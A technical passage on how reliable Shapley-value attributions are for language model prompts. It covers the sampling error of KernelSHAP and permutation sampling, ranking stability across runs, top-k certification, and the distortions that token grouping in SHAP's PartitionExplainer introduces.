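Suppose a 1,000-token prompt raises the log-odds of an answer by 5 over the reference, for example from a probability of 50% to 99.3%. The average credit per token is then 0.005. Suppose also that σ is 0.5, so that a coalition's payoff typically differs from the sum of its members' credits by half a log-odds unit. The table gives the approximate standard error of KernelSHAP, including the factor m/(m − n) in the variance.

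| Model calls | Standard error | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 150,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 600,000 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

With 2,000 calls, a token with a credit of 1 log-odds unit is about 16 standard errors from zero. The average token's credit is a twelfth of the standard error, so it can't be distinguished from zero. Reducing the error to the size of that credit takes about 150,000 calls, and separating the credit from zero by two standard errors takes about 600,000.

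The first row understates the standard error. At 1,000 tokens, about half of the coalitions KernelSHAP draws either contain fewer than 24 tokens or leave out fewer than 24, and each of these gives little information about most of the credits. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) calls the emphasis on such coalitions a heuristic. Allowing for their small contribution brings the standard error at 2,000 calls closer to 0.11. The difference mostly disappears by 10,000 calls. Pairing would not help at 2,000 calls, because paired KernelSHAP needs about that many just to have a unique solution.

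Even a standard error of 0.11 is small compared with 1, so the important token remains easy to find. But with 1,000 estimates, even if none of the other tokens had an effect, the most extreme of their estimates would be about 0.2 from zero with a standard error of 0.06, and nearly 0.4 with a standard error of 0.11. An estimate of 0.2 could therefore be pure noise, even if it looks convincing by itself.

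Longer prompts make this worse mainly because they spread the credit more thinly. If a total credit of C is divided evenly among n players, each receives C/n, and the standard error falls to that size at about

$$m\approx\frac{2H\sigma^2n^2}{C^2}$$

The number of calls required grows slightly faster than the square of the prompt length. With the same σ and total credit, a 50-word prompt needs only about 220 calls by this formula, or nearer 300 with a correction for the small sample. The 1,000-token prompt is 20 times as long and needs almost 700 times as many calls. Detecting a single token worth 1 takes far fewer calls at either length. On the long prompt, it mainly requires enough coalitions to make the solution unique, with some to spare.

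A stopping rule scaled to the largest credits can end sampling long before most credits are reliable. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard error falls below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest credits. If the credits in the example run from 0 to 1, sampling would stop after about 40,000 calls. The top token's credit would then be accurate to about 1%, but the average token's credit would be only half its own standard error.

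If σ were 1 instead of 0.5, every standard error in the table would double, and each level of precision would take four times as many calls. A user can estimate σ² from the residuals of the fitted regression, but near the minimum budget the regression overfits and the residuals are too small. With 2,000 coalitions and 1,000 tokens, the mean squared residual is only about half of σ². Dividing the sum of squared residuals by m − n + 1 instead of m corrects for this.

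Covert and Lee recommend a more direct check, which doesn't assume a constant σ². It involves running several independent estimates on smaller samples, measuring their variance, and scaling it down in proportion to the size of the full sample. The scaling worked in their experiments because the variance times the number of samples stayed constant as sampling went on. On a long prompt, where the check would be most useful, it takes many model calls because each smaller sample must be well above n.

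### Errors measured on a 49-word prompt

Mohammadi's word games provide a rare measurement of these errors on language model prompts. They cover 16 questions about flights, each divided into 49 players, 16 about hotels, with 45 players each, and 16 about smartphones, with 40 each. He ran them on four models with public weights: Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. Every game used 1,000 random orders, without reversing them. In total, this took almost nine million prompts, counting every step of every order, including repeats.

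He read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from each model and rescaled them to sum to one, so the payoffs contain no randomness from sampling answers. The standard error of a word is the standard deviation of its 1,000 marginal contributions divided by √1,000. Multiplying the standard error by √1,000 gives s, which can be used to calculate the standard error for a smaller budget.

The table does this for Muse Glimmer's answer to the flight question. It lists the four words with the largest credits outside the prices and travel times, then the prices and travel times. The last column is the expected standard error with 20 orders, about as many as 1,000 calls allow.

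| Player | Estimated credit | Standard error, 1,000 orders | Expected standard error, 20 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B." in the instruction | −1.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| "B:" before the second flight | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| "or" in the instruction | −0.72 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| "A" in the instruction | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 2 hours | −0.37 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 5 hours | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 200 dollars | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
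| 350 dollars | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

With 1,000 orders, seven of the eight credits are clearly different from zero, and the eighth, for the 350-dollar price, is only 1.5 standard errors away. With 1,000 calls, the three largest credits would probably still be clearly different from zero, but none of the credits for prices and travel times would be. That is many calls for a single short question, yet they would show almost nothing about how the model weighs price against time.

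Words with large credits also have large errors. The value of s is about 1.6 for "B." and about 0.6 for the 200-dollar price. A formula that used the same s for all players would therefore be wrong by a factor of more than two within this one prompt.

To see how close such estimates come to exact values, Mohammadi needed a game small enough to solve. He divided the flight question into ten spans of words instead of 49 players and had Qwen 3.8 27B answer all 1,024 combinations. He then compared the exact Shapley values with estimates from random orders:

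| Random orders | Largest error among the ten players (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of orders should divide the error by about 3.2, the square root of ten. The largest error among the ten players fell by factors of 3.0 and 2.8, which is close for a maximum over so few players. At each of the three sample sizes, all ten exact values lay within 1.96 standard errors of their estimates.

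The experiment supports the square-root law and the error bars, but a ten-player game is too small to need sampling in practice. Sampling 100 orders takes up to about 900 calls, and an exact solution takes 1,024. Mohammadi also notes that one selected example does not establish how often the intervals contain the exact value in general.

There are no exact values to compare with for the full game of 49 players, so Mohammadi extended Qwen's run on the same question from 1,000 to 10,000 orders. The largest change in any player's credit was 0.063 log-odds. One of the 49 new estimates fell outside its earlier 95% interval. This is consistent with accurate intervals, which would leave about two outside, given that the longer run includes the first 1,000 orders. A change of 0.063 is small compared with the −1.30 credited to "B." in Muse Glimmer's answer, but it is a third of the credit that the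 200-dollar price earned there.

### What the intervals cover

Mohammadi's confidence intervals account for error from sampling the orders, but not for the choice of game. Each interval applies to a single word. Of 49 intervals at the 95% level, two or three can be expected to miss the true value by chance, so they do not support a claim about all the words at once, such as a complete ranking.

Showing that one word received more credit than another requires a standard error for the difference. Mohammadi subtracts one word's marginal contribution from the other's within each order, then measures how much these differences vary across orders. For Muse Glimmer's answer, the two-hour flight's travel time received 0.17 more credit towards "B" than the other travel time, with a standard error of 0.04, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

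The prices and travel times together received 11.2% of all credit in absolute value, with an interval from 9.8% to 12.4%. Mohammadi estimated the interval by drawing 1,000 new samples of 1,000 orders from the original ones, with replacement, and recalculating the share for each sample. He warns that this approximation can be unreliable for totals of absolute credit when credits are close to zero, because the absolute value function has a kink at zero.

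On a small budget, the absolute values cause a larger problem because they turn noise into credit. If a word has a true credit of zero and a standard error of 0.14, its estimate has an average absolute value of 0.11. Thirty such words would add more than 3 log-odds of false credit, compared with a total of about 7 in Muse Glimmer's answer. The prices' share in an attribution from 20 orders could therefore be misleading even if each estimate were unbiased. More sampling shrinks this bias along with the standard errors.

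The intervals are also calculated as if the stored payoffs were correct, which is questionable for Qwen, one of the four models. Its log-odds for the same prompt shifted by up to 0.25 depending on which other prompts the software processed alongside it, and by up to 0.31 when Mohammadi restricted the output to the two letters. For the other three models, the corresponding shifts were at most about a millionth. Averaging over many prompts may cancel much of this error, but an error in a stored payoff stays the same however many orders reuse it. Both convergence checks used Qwen. They confirm that the averages converge with the stored payoffs as the number of orders grows, but they cannot detect errors in those payoffs.

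## Do repeated runs rank the same tokens highest?

Readers often see an attribution as a short list of important words or a heatmap in which a few words stand out, so the order of the words matters more than their exact scores. In a lending example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two runs of SHAP on the same model and refused applicant had no top-three features in common. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, and the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

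### Measuring agreement between runs

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. If token i has rank r_i in one run and r′_i in the other, and there are no ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i (r_i-r'_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Every token counts equally, so on a long prompt the result depends mostly on commas, articles and other tokens whose ranking few people care about.

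Top-k overlap is the number of tokens that appear among the k highest in both runs. It ignores the order within the top k and everything below rank k. Two random rankings of n tokens have an average top-k overlap of k²/n. A top-5 overlap of 1 is therefore no better than chance on a 25-token prompt, but well above chance on a 1,000-token prompt. Some papers instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. Two top-5 lists that share three tokens have a Jaccard index of 3/7, or 0.43.

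Rankings also depend on whether one sorts by signed or absolute credit. In Muse Glimmer's answer to the flight question, "B." in the instruction has a credit of −1.30, so it ranks first by absolute credit and last by signed credit.

### When two tokens trade places

Suppose the estimates for two tokens have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error, SE. The error of their difference is then √2 times as large. If Δ is the gap between the exact values, the chance that a run puts the two tokens in the wrong order is

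$$P(\text{wrong order})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\text{SE}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens more often than an error in a single run.

| Gap between the exact values | Wrong order in one run | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard errors | 36% | 46% |
| 1 standard error | 24% | 36% |
| 2 standard errors | 8% | 14% |
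| 3 standard errors | 1.7% | 3.3% |

The errors of two tokens can be correlated. Permutation sampling gives the credit for a joint effect to whichever word arrives later, so an overestimate for one tends to come with an underestimate for the other. In the three-player game, the difference between the credits of a and b averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 2.2 across orders. The standard deviation would be 1.6 if the two credits varied independently. Reducing the chance of ranking a and b wrongly to 5% therefore takes about 53 unpaired orders, rather than the 28 needed if they were independent.

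Mohammadi's standard error for the gap of 0.17 between the two travel times in Muse Glimmer's answer accounts for this dependence. With 20 orders, the standard error would be about 0.28, and about 27% of runs would reverse the ranking of the two.

Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, point out that such correlations affect how well a method finds the top k but not its mean squared error, which depends only on each player's own variance. In their experiments, the methods that estimated all the values best were not always the best at finding the top k.

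### Many nearly equal tokens

A long prompt usually has many tokens with similar credits, and small errors are enough to shuffle them. If the exact credits have a standard deviation of τ across tokens and each estimate has the same standard error, the correlation between two independent runs is about

$$r\approx\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}$$

This is the ordinary correlation, but Spearman's is only slightly lower when the credits are roughly normal.

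Suppose again that one token in a 1,000-token prompt has a credit of 1, and that the credits of the other 999 have a standard deviation of 0.01. KernelSHAP with 10,000 calls has a standard error of about 0.02, so most estimates lie within 0.04 of the exact value. This error is small relative to the top token's credit, so that token ranks first in every run. But for the other tokens, the correlation between two runs' estimates is only about 0.2, and places two to five mostly go to tokens whose credits were overestimated by chance. Raising the correlation to 0.9 would take about 340,000 calls.

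Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a way to decide how far down a ranking to trust. They run the explainer many times, estimate the distribution of each player's credit, and measure how much the distributions p and q of two players overlap:

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number of top players whose pairwise distances all reach a chosen threshold.

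The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because reversals can be frequent even when the distance is high. For two normal distributions with the same spread, a gap of one standard error gives a distance of 0.55. A gap of two gives 0.81, but about 8% of runs would still reverse the players. At a threshold of 0.95, about 1% of runs would reverse them.

In a synthetic test, Conti and colleagues kept the exact importances between 0 and 0.4 and added more features. The reliable part of the ranking became shorter, as expected when more values share the same range. Their experiments on real data used 50 runs for each input. At 2,000 calls per run, that would take 100,000 calls for one prompt. Anyone who made that many calls would do better to average the 50 runs, which divides the standard error by about seven.

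### An experiment with BERT classifiers

The most direct measurement of ranking stability on text is in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023), which used an older generation of models. It tested two versions of BERT, a small language model. One was trained to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and the other to choose which of three logical relations holds between two sentences from the MNLI dataset. Yang, Yin and colleagues ran each estimator with five random seeds on 500 texts from each dataset, replacing absent tokens with padding. The table gives the average agreement between pairs of runs on Yelp.

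| Estimator | Spearman | Top-5 overlap | Top-10 overlap | Mean squared error between runs | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.45 | 0.00 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 2.47 | 0.82 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 4.38 | 0.03 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 6.93 | 0.01 | 123 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 7.02 | 0.01 | 184 |

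With 200 samples, two runs shared only about one of their top five tokens. Even with 8,000 samples, more than one of the five differed between runs. The MNLI rankings were somewhat more stable, with Spearman correlations of 0.24 at 200 samples, 0.52 at 2,000 and 0.76 at 8,000.

Stability fell as texts grew longer, and Yang and colleagues found a clear loss even at 20 tokens. Their explanation is that individual words and phrases can strongly affect the label, while a fixed number of samples covers a smaller share of the possible phrases as texts grow. Longer texts also spread credit over more tokens, which narrows the gaps between their scores and probably contributes to the loss.

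A small mean squared error did not imply a stable ranking. On Yelp, KernelSHAP with 25 samples had the smallest error but almost no rank agreement. When there are too few samples for a unique solution, Captum's fitting routine tends to return small credits, and two lists of numbers close to zero have similar values even when they rank the tokens differently. The error likely jumped at 200 samples because some reviews probably have close to 200 tokens, for which 200 samples are barely enough to determine a unique solution.

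Comparing the two methods by number of samples is misleading. Each sample in permutation sampling is a complete ordering of the tokens, so 25 samples take about 5,000 model calls on a 200-token review. Running time is a fairer comparison, although it also depends on how the software is written. At the speed of its longest run, KernelSHAP could have processed about 12,000 samples in the 184 seconds that permutation sampling took per review.

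By that measure, neither method is clearly better. On Yelp, permutation sampling had a much higher Spearman correlation than KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples, but KernelSHAP had the higher top-5 overlap and took a third less time. On MNLI, KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples scored higher on all three measures of agreement and took 89 seconds, compared with 128 for permutation sampling. The Yelp result fits the error formulas, since permutation sampling's smaller errors for unimportant tokens help it order the bottom of the list. Spearman correlation depends on the order of the whole list, so it is a poor basis for choosing a method when only the top five words matter.

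Yang and colleagues call a Spearman correlation above 0.40 acceptable, following a guide that labels it "moderate". This is a low standard for a list of top words. With 2,000 samples on Yelp, the correlation was 0.37, just below the threshold, and about half of the top five words changed between runs.

### Predicting the benefit of more calls

Giving each run c times as many samples divides the squared standard error by c. If two runs with the original budget have a correlation of r, the formula for nearly equal tokens then predicts a new correlation of

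$$r_c=\frac{c\,r}{1+(c-1)\,r}$$

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions. With it, two short runs are enough to estimate the necessary budget, provided each has well over n calls.

Results from BERT allow a rough check of the formula. It predicts that going from 2,000 to 8,000 KernelSHAP samples should raise the Yelp correlation from 0.37 to 0.70 and the MNLI correlation from 0.52 to 0.81. The reported values at 8,000 samples are 0.63 and 0.76, so the formula somewhat overestimates the gains. It implies that a correlation of 0.9 on Yelp would take at least 42,000 samples per review.

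The predictions are closer for permutation sampling. Yang and colleagues compared the credits from runs of two, three and five orders with those from 25 orders. On Yelp, the same reasoning gives predicted correlations of 0.50, 0.57 and 0.66, and the reported values are 0.52, 0.60 and 0.69. Five orders should take about 37 seconds, a fifth of the time for 25. KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples took 33 seconds and reached a correlation of only 0.51 with the same 25-order credits. This comparison may favour permutation sampling because that method also produced the 25-order credits.

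Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out errors that every run shares. A program that always uses the same seed returns the same ranking each time, with the same sampling error. If the model's answers don't vary, TokenSHAP at a sampling ratio of zero also gives a stable ranking, but that is the leave-one-out ranking, which can differ from the Shapley ranking.

### Certifying the top k

One can also keep sampling until the top of the ranking passes a statistical test. A top-5 set on a prompt of 1,000 tokens is correct only if each of the five tokens belongs above each of the other 995, which makes 4,975 comparisons. Kolpaczki and colleagues show that, when the top-k set is unique, the chance of identifying it correctly is at least one minus the sum of the chances of getting each comparison wrong. Pairs close to the cutoff contribute most to that sum, so extra samples help most there.

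Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, turn this idea into a procedure with a guaranteed error rate. The user chooses k and a tolerated error rate α, such as 10%. The test compares every player in the estimated top k with every player below it, and takes into account that the data themselves selected the apparent winners. When the closest rival is the hardest to rule out, the test for one winner i against its rival j reduces to

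$$\frac{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_i^2+\text{SE}_j^2}}>z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

where z is a quantile of the normal distribution, 1.645 for α = 10%. If both players have the same standard error, the estimated gap must exceed about 2.3 of those standard errors.

Their first algorithm, StableSHAP, estimates each player separately from its own random orders, so it can give more samples to some players than to others:

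1. Draw 100 marginal contributions for each player.
2. Test whether the top k is certain enough, and stop if it is.
3. If a pair fails the test, calculate from its gap and variances how many samples should separate it.
4. Discard the old samples for those two players, draw the new number, and test again.

Discarding data guards against false results, which become more likely if samples are added until a test succeeds. In an example with census data, marital status led by such a wide margin that it needed only the first 100 samples. Most of the extra sampling went to features near the boundary of the top five.

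The second algorithm, SPRT-SHAP, uses KernelSHAP, which computes all credits from the same coalitions, so it can't discard the data for just two players. Instead, it adds 1,000 coalitions at a time and applies a sequential test, which remains valid however often the results are checked but requires stronger evidence.

Both algorithms guarantee that the top k is correct with probability at least 1 − α when they report success. The user can ask for just the correct set or also for the correct order within it. The guarantee assumes normal, unbiased and independent estimates with known variances. KernelSHAP's estimates are not quite independent, but the error rate did not exceed α in the experiments.

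Those experiments used neural networks on five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features. Goldwasser and Hooker repeated each procedure 50 times on 30 inputs per setting and reported the highest error rate for any input. StableSHAP's highest rates reached but never exceeded the chosen limits of 10% and 20%. SPRT-SHAP's stayed at or below 8%, but it often failed to finish within its limit of 50,000 samples. It failed to finish reliably in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and error limit when ranking the top five features in order, and in two of the ten when ranking the top two. It produced results for the unordered sets in every combination.

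StableSHAP produced results in every setting with a limit of 10,000 samples per feature, but it may not finish on every run. The reported error rates cover only inputs on which an algorithm succeeded in at least 90% of its runs, and the paper gives no overall failure rate for either method.

Goldwasser and Hooker also tested rankings after computing them, using SHAP's default budget of 2n + 2,048 samples. On a credit dataset with 20 features, at an error rate of 5%, they could not certify even the top feature on more than a quarter of the inputs.

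Certification would be harder for prompts. In Muse Glimmer's answer, the five-hour travel time has a credit of 0.20 in absolute value and the 200-dollar price has 0.19. With these figures taken at face value, the sample-size formula gives about 22,000 marginal contributions per player at α = 10%, more than twice StableSHAP's limit. Each separately drawn marginal contribution also takes two payoffs, so the first 100 samples per player would take about 10,000 model calls for 50 words and 200,000 for 1,000 tokens, before any test is run.

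A weaker guarantee avoids using calls to separate near ties. Kolpaczki and colleagues describe a criterion from Kariyappa and colleagues that accepts a set if every chosen player is at most ε below the true cutoff and every omitted player is at most ε above it. With ε = 0.05 log-odds, for example, it would not matter which of two words with credits of 0.20 and 0.19 made the list.

### Tests on newer language models

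Few studies have repeated this kind of test on larger language models. The closest is *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), which turned Llama-2-7B and SmolLM3-3B into classifiers for four-option medical questions, with prompts of at most 512 tokens. It attributed a measure of the classifier's uncertainty rather than its preference for an answer. It used Expected Gradients, which averages the model's sensitivity to small changes at random points between the prompt and reference prompts. This method is related to Shapley values but doesn't evaluate coalitions, so the results don't show how many calls KernelSHAP or permutation sampling would need.

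Their agreement thresholds are much stricter than 0.40. For Llama, they required a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 and a mean overlap of at least 75% among the top 20 tokens. The correlation compared rankings of whole sections, such as the question and each answer option. Section rankings are easier to keep stable than token rankings.

On 20 questions, a single calculation with 1,024 samples failed these checks, while an average of three passed. Some of the comparisons set the full average against averages that left out one of the three calculations. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that these averages share most of their data and should agree better than independent runs would. They also repeated the full calculation with two other seeds.

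On four synthetic questions for a classifier built on SmolLM3, the token rankings were stable but the values were inaccurate. Changing the number of samples and the seed left the token order almost unchanged, with a median correlation of 0.995. But the sum of the contributions missed its required total by a median of 0.065, against a tolerance of 0.01. With a different reference, the correlation was 0.984 and the median error in the total was 0.64. The reverse happened with BERT at 25 samples, where the values barely differed but their order was nearly random. Users who need both the order and the values therefore have to check each separately.

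*ShapLoRA* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between three seeds, but it scores components of a model's fine-tuning weights, not pieces of a prompt. Patel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano to divide credit among the sources behind a search answer. They compared estimated rankings with those from full Shapley values, which measures accuracy rather than agreement between seeds.

No published study seems to have compared Shapley attributions across random seeds on prompts of thousands of tokens. The BERT results and the error formulas both suggest that full token rankings for such prompts would be unstable with a few thousand model calls. They can't predict how often the top five tokens would change, because that depends on how much larger the top tokens' attributions are than the others in a particular prompt.

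### Retraining the model

Retraining the model with a different seed can also change the rankings. The new model may be equally accurate but rely on different words, so its exact Shapley values differ too. More calls reduce disagreement between runs on one model, but they can't remove this difference between models.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared how much feature rankings change when KernelSHAP is rerun and when the network is retrained, using a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. They counted a pair of features as unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. When they reran KernelSHAP 20 times on one fixed neural network with different background data, which fill in for absent features, 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 background examples and 4% with 200. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% were unstable.

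Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explainer's seed separately on four tabular datasets. Changing the training seed generally caused more disagreement on the two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while changing the explainer's seed caused more on the two with about 45,000.

In both studies, changing the explainer's seed also changed the background data, which changes the reference and therefore the game's exact Shapley values. Some of the disagreement attributed to the explainer therefore comes from differences between exact values rather than from sampling error. Prompt attributions that replace removed tokens with a fixed placeholder, such as underscores, don't have this source of variation.

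The formula for reversals also applies to retraining if we treat the variation between models as the noise. Caraker and colleagues checked it on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. For gaps between 0.5 and 1 times the standard deviation of the difference, it predicted that 22.7% of comparisons would flip, and 22.9% did. For smaller gaps, it predicted 40%, but only 18% flipped.

Evidence on retrained language models comes from methods other than Shapley values. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, with five seeds and ranked tokens by the attention they received. About 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs were unstable, including "not" and "bad", which changed order 40% of the time. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes an easier case, in which 100 fine-tuned models all classified the test set perfectly.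 Their explanations came from a method that traces the output back through the network's layers. These explanations were almost identical on a simple task and slightly less similar when the words were shuffled during training.

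## What distortions does grouping tokens introduce?

On a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a few thousand model calls can find the largest credits but not rank the rest. Grouping tokens leaves fewer credits to estimate. Many users group tokens without choosing to, because SHAP's general interface selects a grouping method, PartitionExplainer, whenever the input is text, according to SHAP's notebook *Partition explainer*. PartitionExplainer's credits can differ from Shapley values in two ways. Grouping changes how joint effects are divided, and increasing the budget doesn't correct this. A small budget also leaves some groups unsplit, and the tokens in each of those groups receive equal credit even if their effects differ.

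### The Owen value

In 1977 Guillermo Owen proposed a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. It averages marginal contributions only over orders in which the members of each group arrive together. Suppose there are K groups and player i belongs to group $G_k$. In the notation of Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, lightly adapted, the Owen value is

$$\sum_{T\subseteq\mathcal G\setminus\{G_k\}}\frac{|T|!\,(K-|T|-1)!}{K!}\sum_{S\subseteq G_k\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|G_k|-|S|-1)!}{|G_k|!}\left[v(Q_T\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_T\cup S)\right]$$

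where $\mathcal G$ is the set of groups and $Q_T$ contains all the players of the groups in T. The other groups are either completely present or completely absent. Only i's own group can be partly present.

A partition tree repeats this at every scale. It splits the prompt into two groups, each group into two smaller ones, and so on down to single tokens. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, found no published formula for such trees and derived one. Let T be a group with halves T₁ and T₂, let token i be in T₁, and let Q be the tokens outside T that are already present. Then

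$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,T_1)$$

The recursion starts with the whole prompt as T and with Q empty. It ends at a single token i, whose value is the marginal contribution v(Q ∪ {i}) − v(Q). This is equivalent to adding tokens in a random order where, at every split, either half is equally likely to be added first. Four tokens in two pairs can be added in eight such orders, compared with 24 when any order is allowed.

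One example is a game with four tokens whose value is 1 if a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise. The fourth token, d, is irrelevant. When tokens are added one at a time, whichever of a, b and c comes last gets credit for the full increase from 0 to 1. Each of the three comes last among them in 8 of the 24 orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

If the tree pairs a with b and c with d, token c arrives after both a and b whenever its pair comes second, which happens in half of the allowed orders. In the other half, the last of the three is a or b, equally often. The Owen values are therefore 1/4 each for a and b and 1/2 for c. If the tree instead pairs a with d and b with c, a gets 1/2 and b and c get 1/4 each.

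| Method | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Owen value, groups {a, b} and {c, d} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Owen value, groups {d, a} and {b, c} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Groups {a, b} and {c, d}, stopped after the first split | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The three important tokens play identical roles, so the symmetry axiom requires that they get equal credit. The tree violates that axiom, but efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom still hold. On a real prompt, an answer might depend jointly on four words in one sentence and one word in another. If the tree separates the two sentences, the single word gets half of that joint effect instead of the fifth it would get from its Shapley value.

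According to SHAP's documentation, Owen and Shapley values agree for linear models. They also agree when no interaction involves more than two players, so the tree distorts only interactions of three or more. The reverse of every order the tree allows is also allowed, so two interacting players split their joint effect equally, as in paired sampling.

One can gauge this distortion by recomputing the Owen values with a different tree. Averaging over every way of assigning the tokens to positions in the tree would restore symmetry and give the Shapley values. In the example, the values for a, b and c each average to 1/3 over the three ways of pairing the tokens. However, most of the reassigned trees would group unrelated tokens and lose the benefits of grouping.

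### How PartitionExplainer spends its calls

PartitionExplainer gets its tree from the masker, the component that hides tokens. For text, the groups are continuous stretches of the prompt. A copy of the source code, SHAP's *_partition.py*, then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the payoffs of the reference and the complete prompt, and put the whole prompt in a queue with a weight of 1.
2. Take the entry with the largest weighted payoff change. Each entry is a group together with a context, the tokens outside the group that are present.
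3. If the entry is a single token, add its weighted payoff change to that token's credit.
4. Otherwise, evaluate two new prompts, one with the context and the left half of the group, the other with the context and the right half.
5. Replace the entry with four new ones, which cover each half with the other half absent and with it present. Each has half the weight of the old entry.
6. Repeat until the queue is empty or the calls run out. The default limit is 500, including the two calls in the first step.

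When the model calls run out, the code assigns each remaining payoff change to the group it belongs to, which is an internal node of the tree. The function `lower_credit` then divides this credit between the node's two branches in proportion to their token counts, so every token in an unsplit group gets an equal share. The SHAP notebook confirms that credit often stays on internal nodes. It says this is acceptable for text and images, where credit for a contiguous chunk makes sense, but that other explainers are preferable for tables.

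In the four-token game, the first split gives {a, b} and {c, d} half a unit each. If the calls run out there, every token gets 1/4, including d, which contributes nothing. If calls remain, the two groups tie for the next split, and the code picks one at random. Splitting {c, d} in the context of a and b moves d's credit to c and produces the correct Owen values. Splitting {a, b} in the context of c and d changes nothing, so d keeps its 1/4.

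Apart from such ties, the procedure makes no random choices. Repeated runs on a model with fixed payoffs therefore give nearly identical rankings, and comparing random seeds can't detect either distortion. Checking the field "hierarchical_values" in the raw output is more useful, because it holds each node's credit before the code passes it down. It shows how much of a token's credit comes from splitting down to that token and how much is a share of a group's leftover credit.

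The queue can also miss effects that cancel out. If one half of a sentence raises the payoff by 1 and the other half lowers it by 1, the sentence as a whole may have no effect. Its priority is then zero, and both halves can end up with no credit even though each has a strong effect.

When an answer has many tokens, the explainer attributes each output token separately but uses a single queue for all of them. It ranks groups by the largest change in any output. A group that modestly affects only one output token may therefore stay unsplit while the explainer uses its calls on other groups.

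The code also has a fixed_context option that evaluates each group in only one context. For 1,024 tokens, this reduces the full calculation to about 2,000 calls, but the joint effect of each pair of halves stays on the internal node even after every group has been split. In the four-token game with groups {a, b} and {c, d}, if the rest of the prompt is always present, a and b each get 1/4, c gets 3/4 and the irrelevant d gets −1/4.

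### How far 500 calls go

In a balanced tree, level k has 2^k groups. The explainer must split each of them in 2^k contexts, at two calls per split. Adding up the levels for n tokens gives

$$2\left(1+4+16+\dots+\frac{n^2}{4}\right)=\frac{2(n^2-1)}{3}$$

The recurrence in *ShapBPT* gives the same total, although the paper's closed formula has an exponent that is one too low. The table applies the recurrence to 1,024 tokens and includes the two calls for the reference and the complete prompt.

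| Levels split | Groups | Tokens per group | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 512 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 172 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 684 |
| 7 | 128 | 8 | 10,924 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 699,052 |

Spread evenly, 500 calls resolve only 16 blocks of 64 tokens. The blocks' credits are exact Owen values and take 172 calls to compute, whereas exact Shapley values for 16 blocks would take 65,536. But within a block, differences between tokens are mostly meaningless at this budget. The default limit is enough to split every group only in prompts of up to about 26 tokens. Splitting the 49-piece flight question completely would take roughly 1,800 calls.

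The tree must also be balanced for the number of model calls to grow quadratically with the number of tokens. A tree that separates one token at a time would require evaluating all 2^n coalitions, and its Owen values would still generally differ from the Shapley values.

PartitionExplainer distributes its calls unevenly, so it does better when a single token matters. Suppose one token in 1,024 adds the same amount in every context and the others add nothing. At each level, the explainer splits only the group that contains this token, but it must do so in twice as many contexts as at the level above. With 500 calls, it reaches a group of four tokens in nearly all contexts. Each of the four, including the decisive token, then receives about 24% of the credit.

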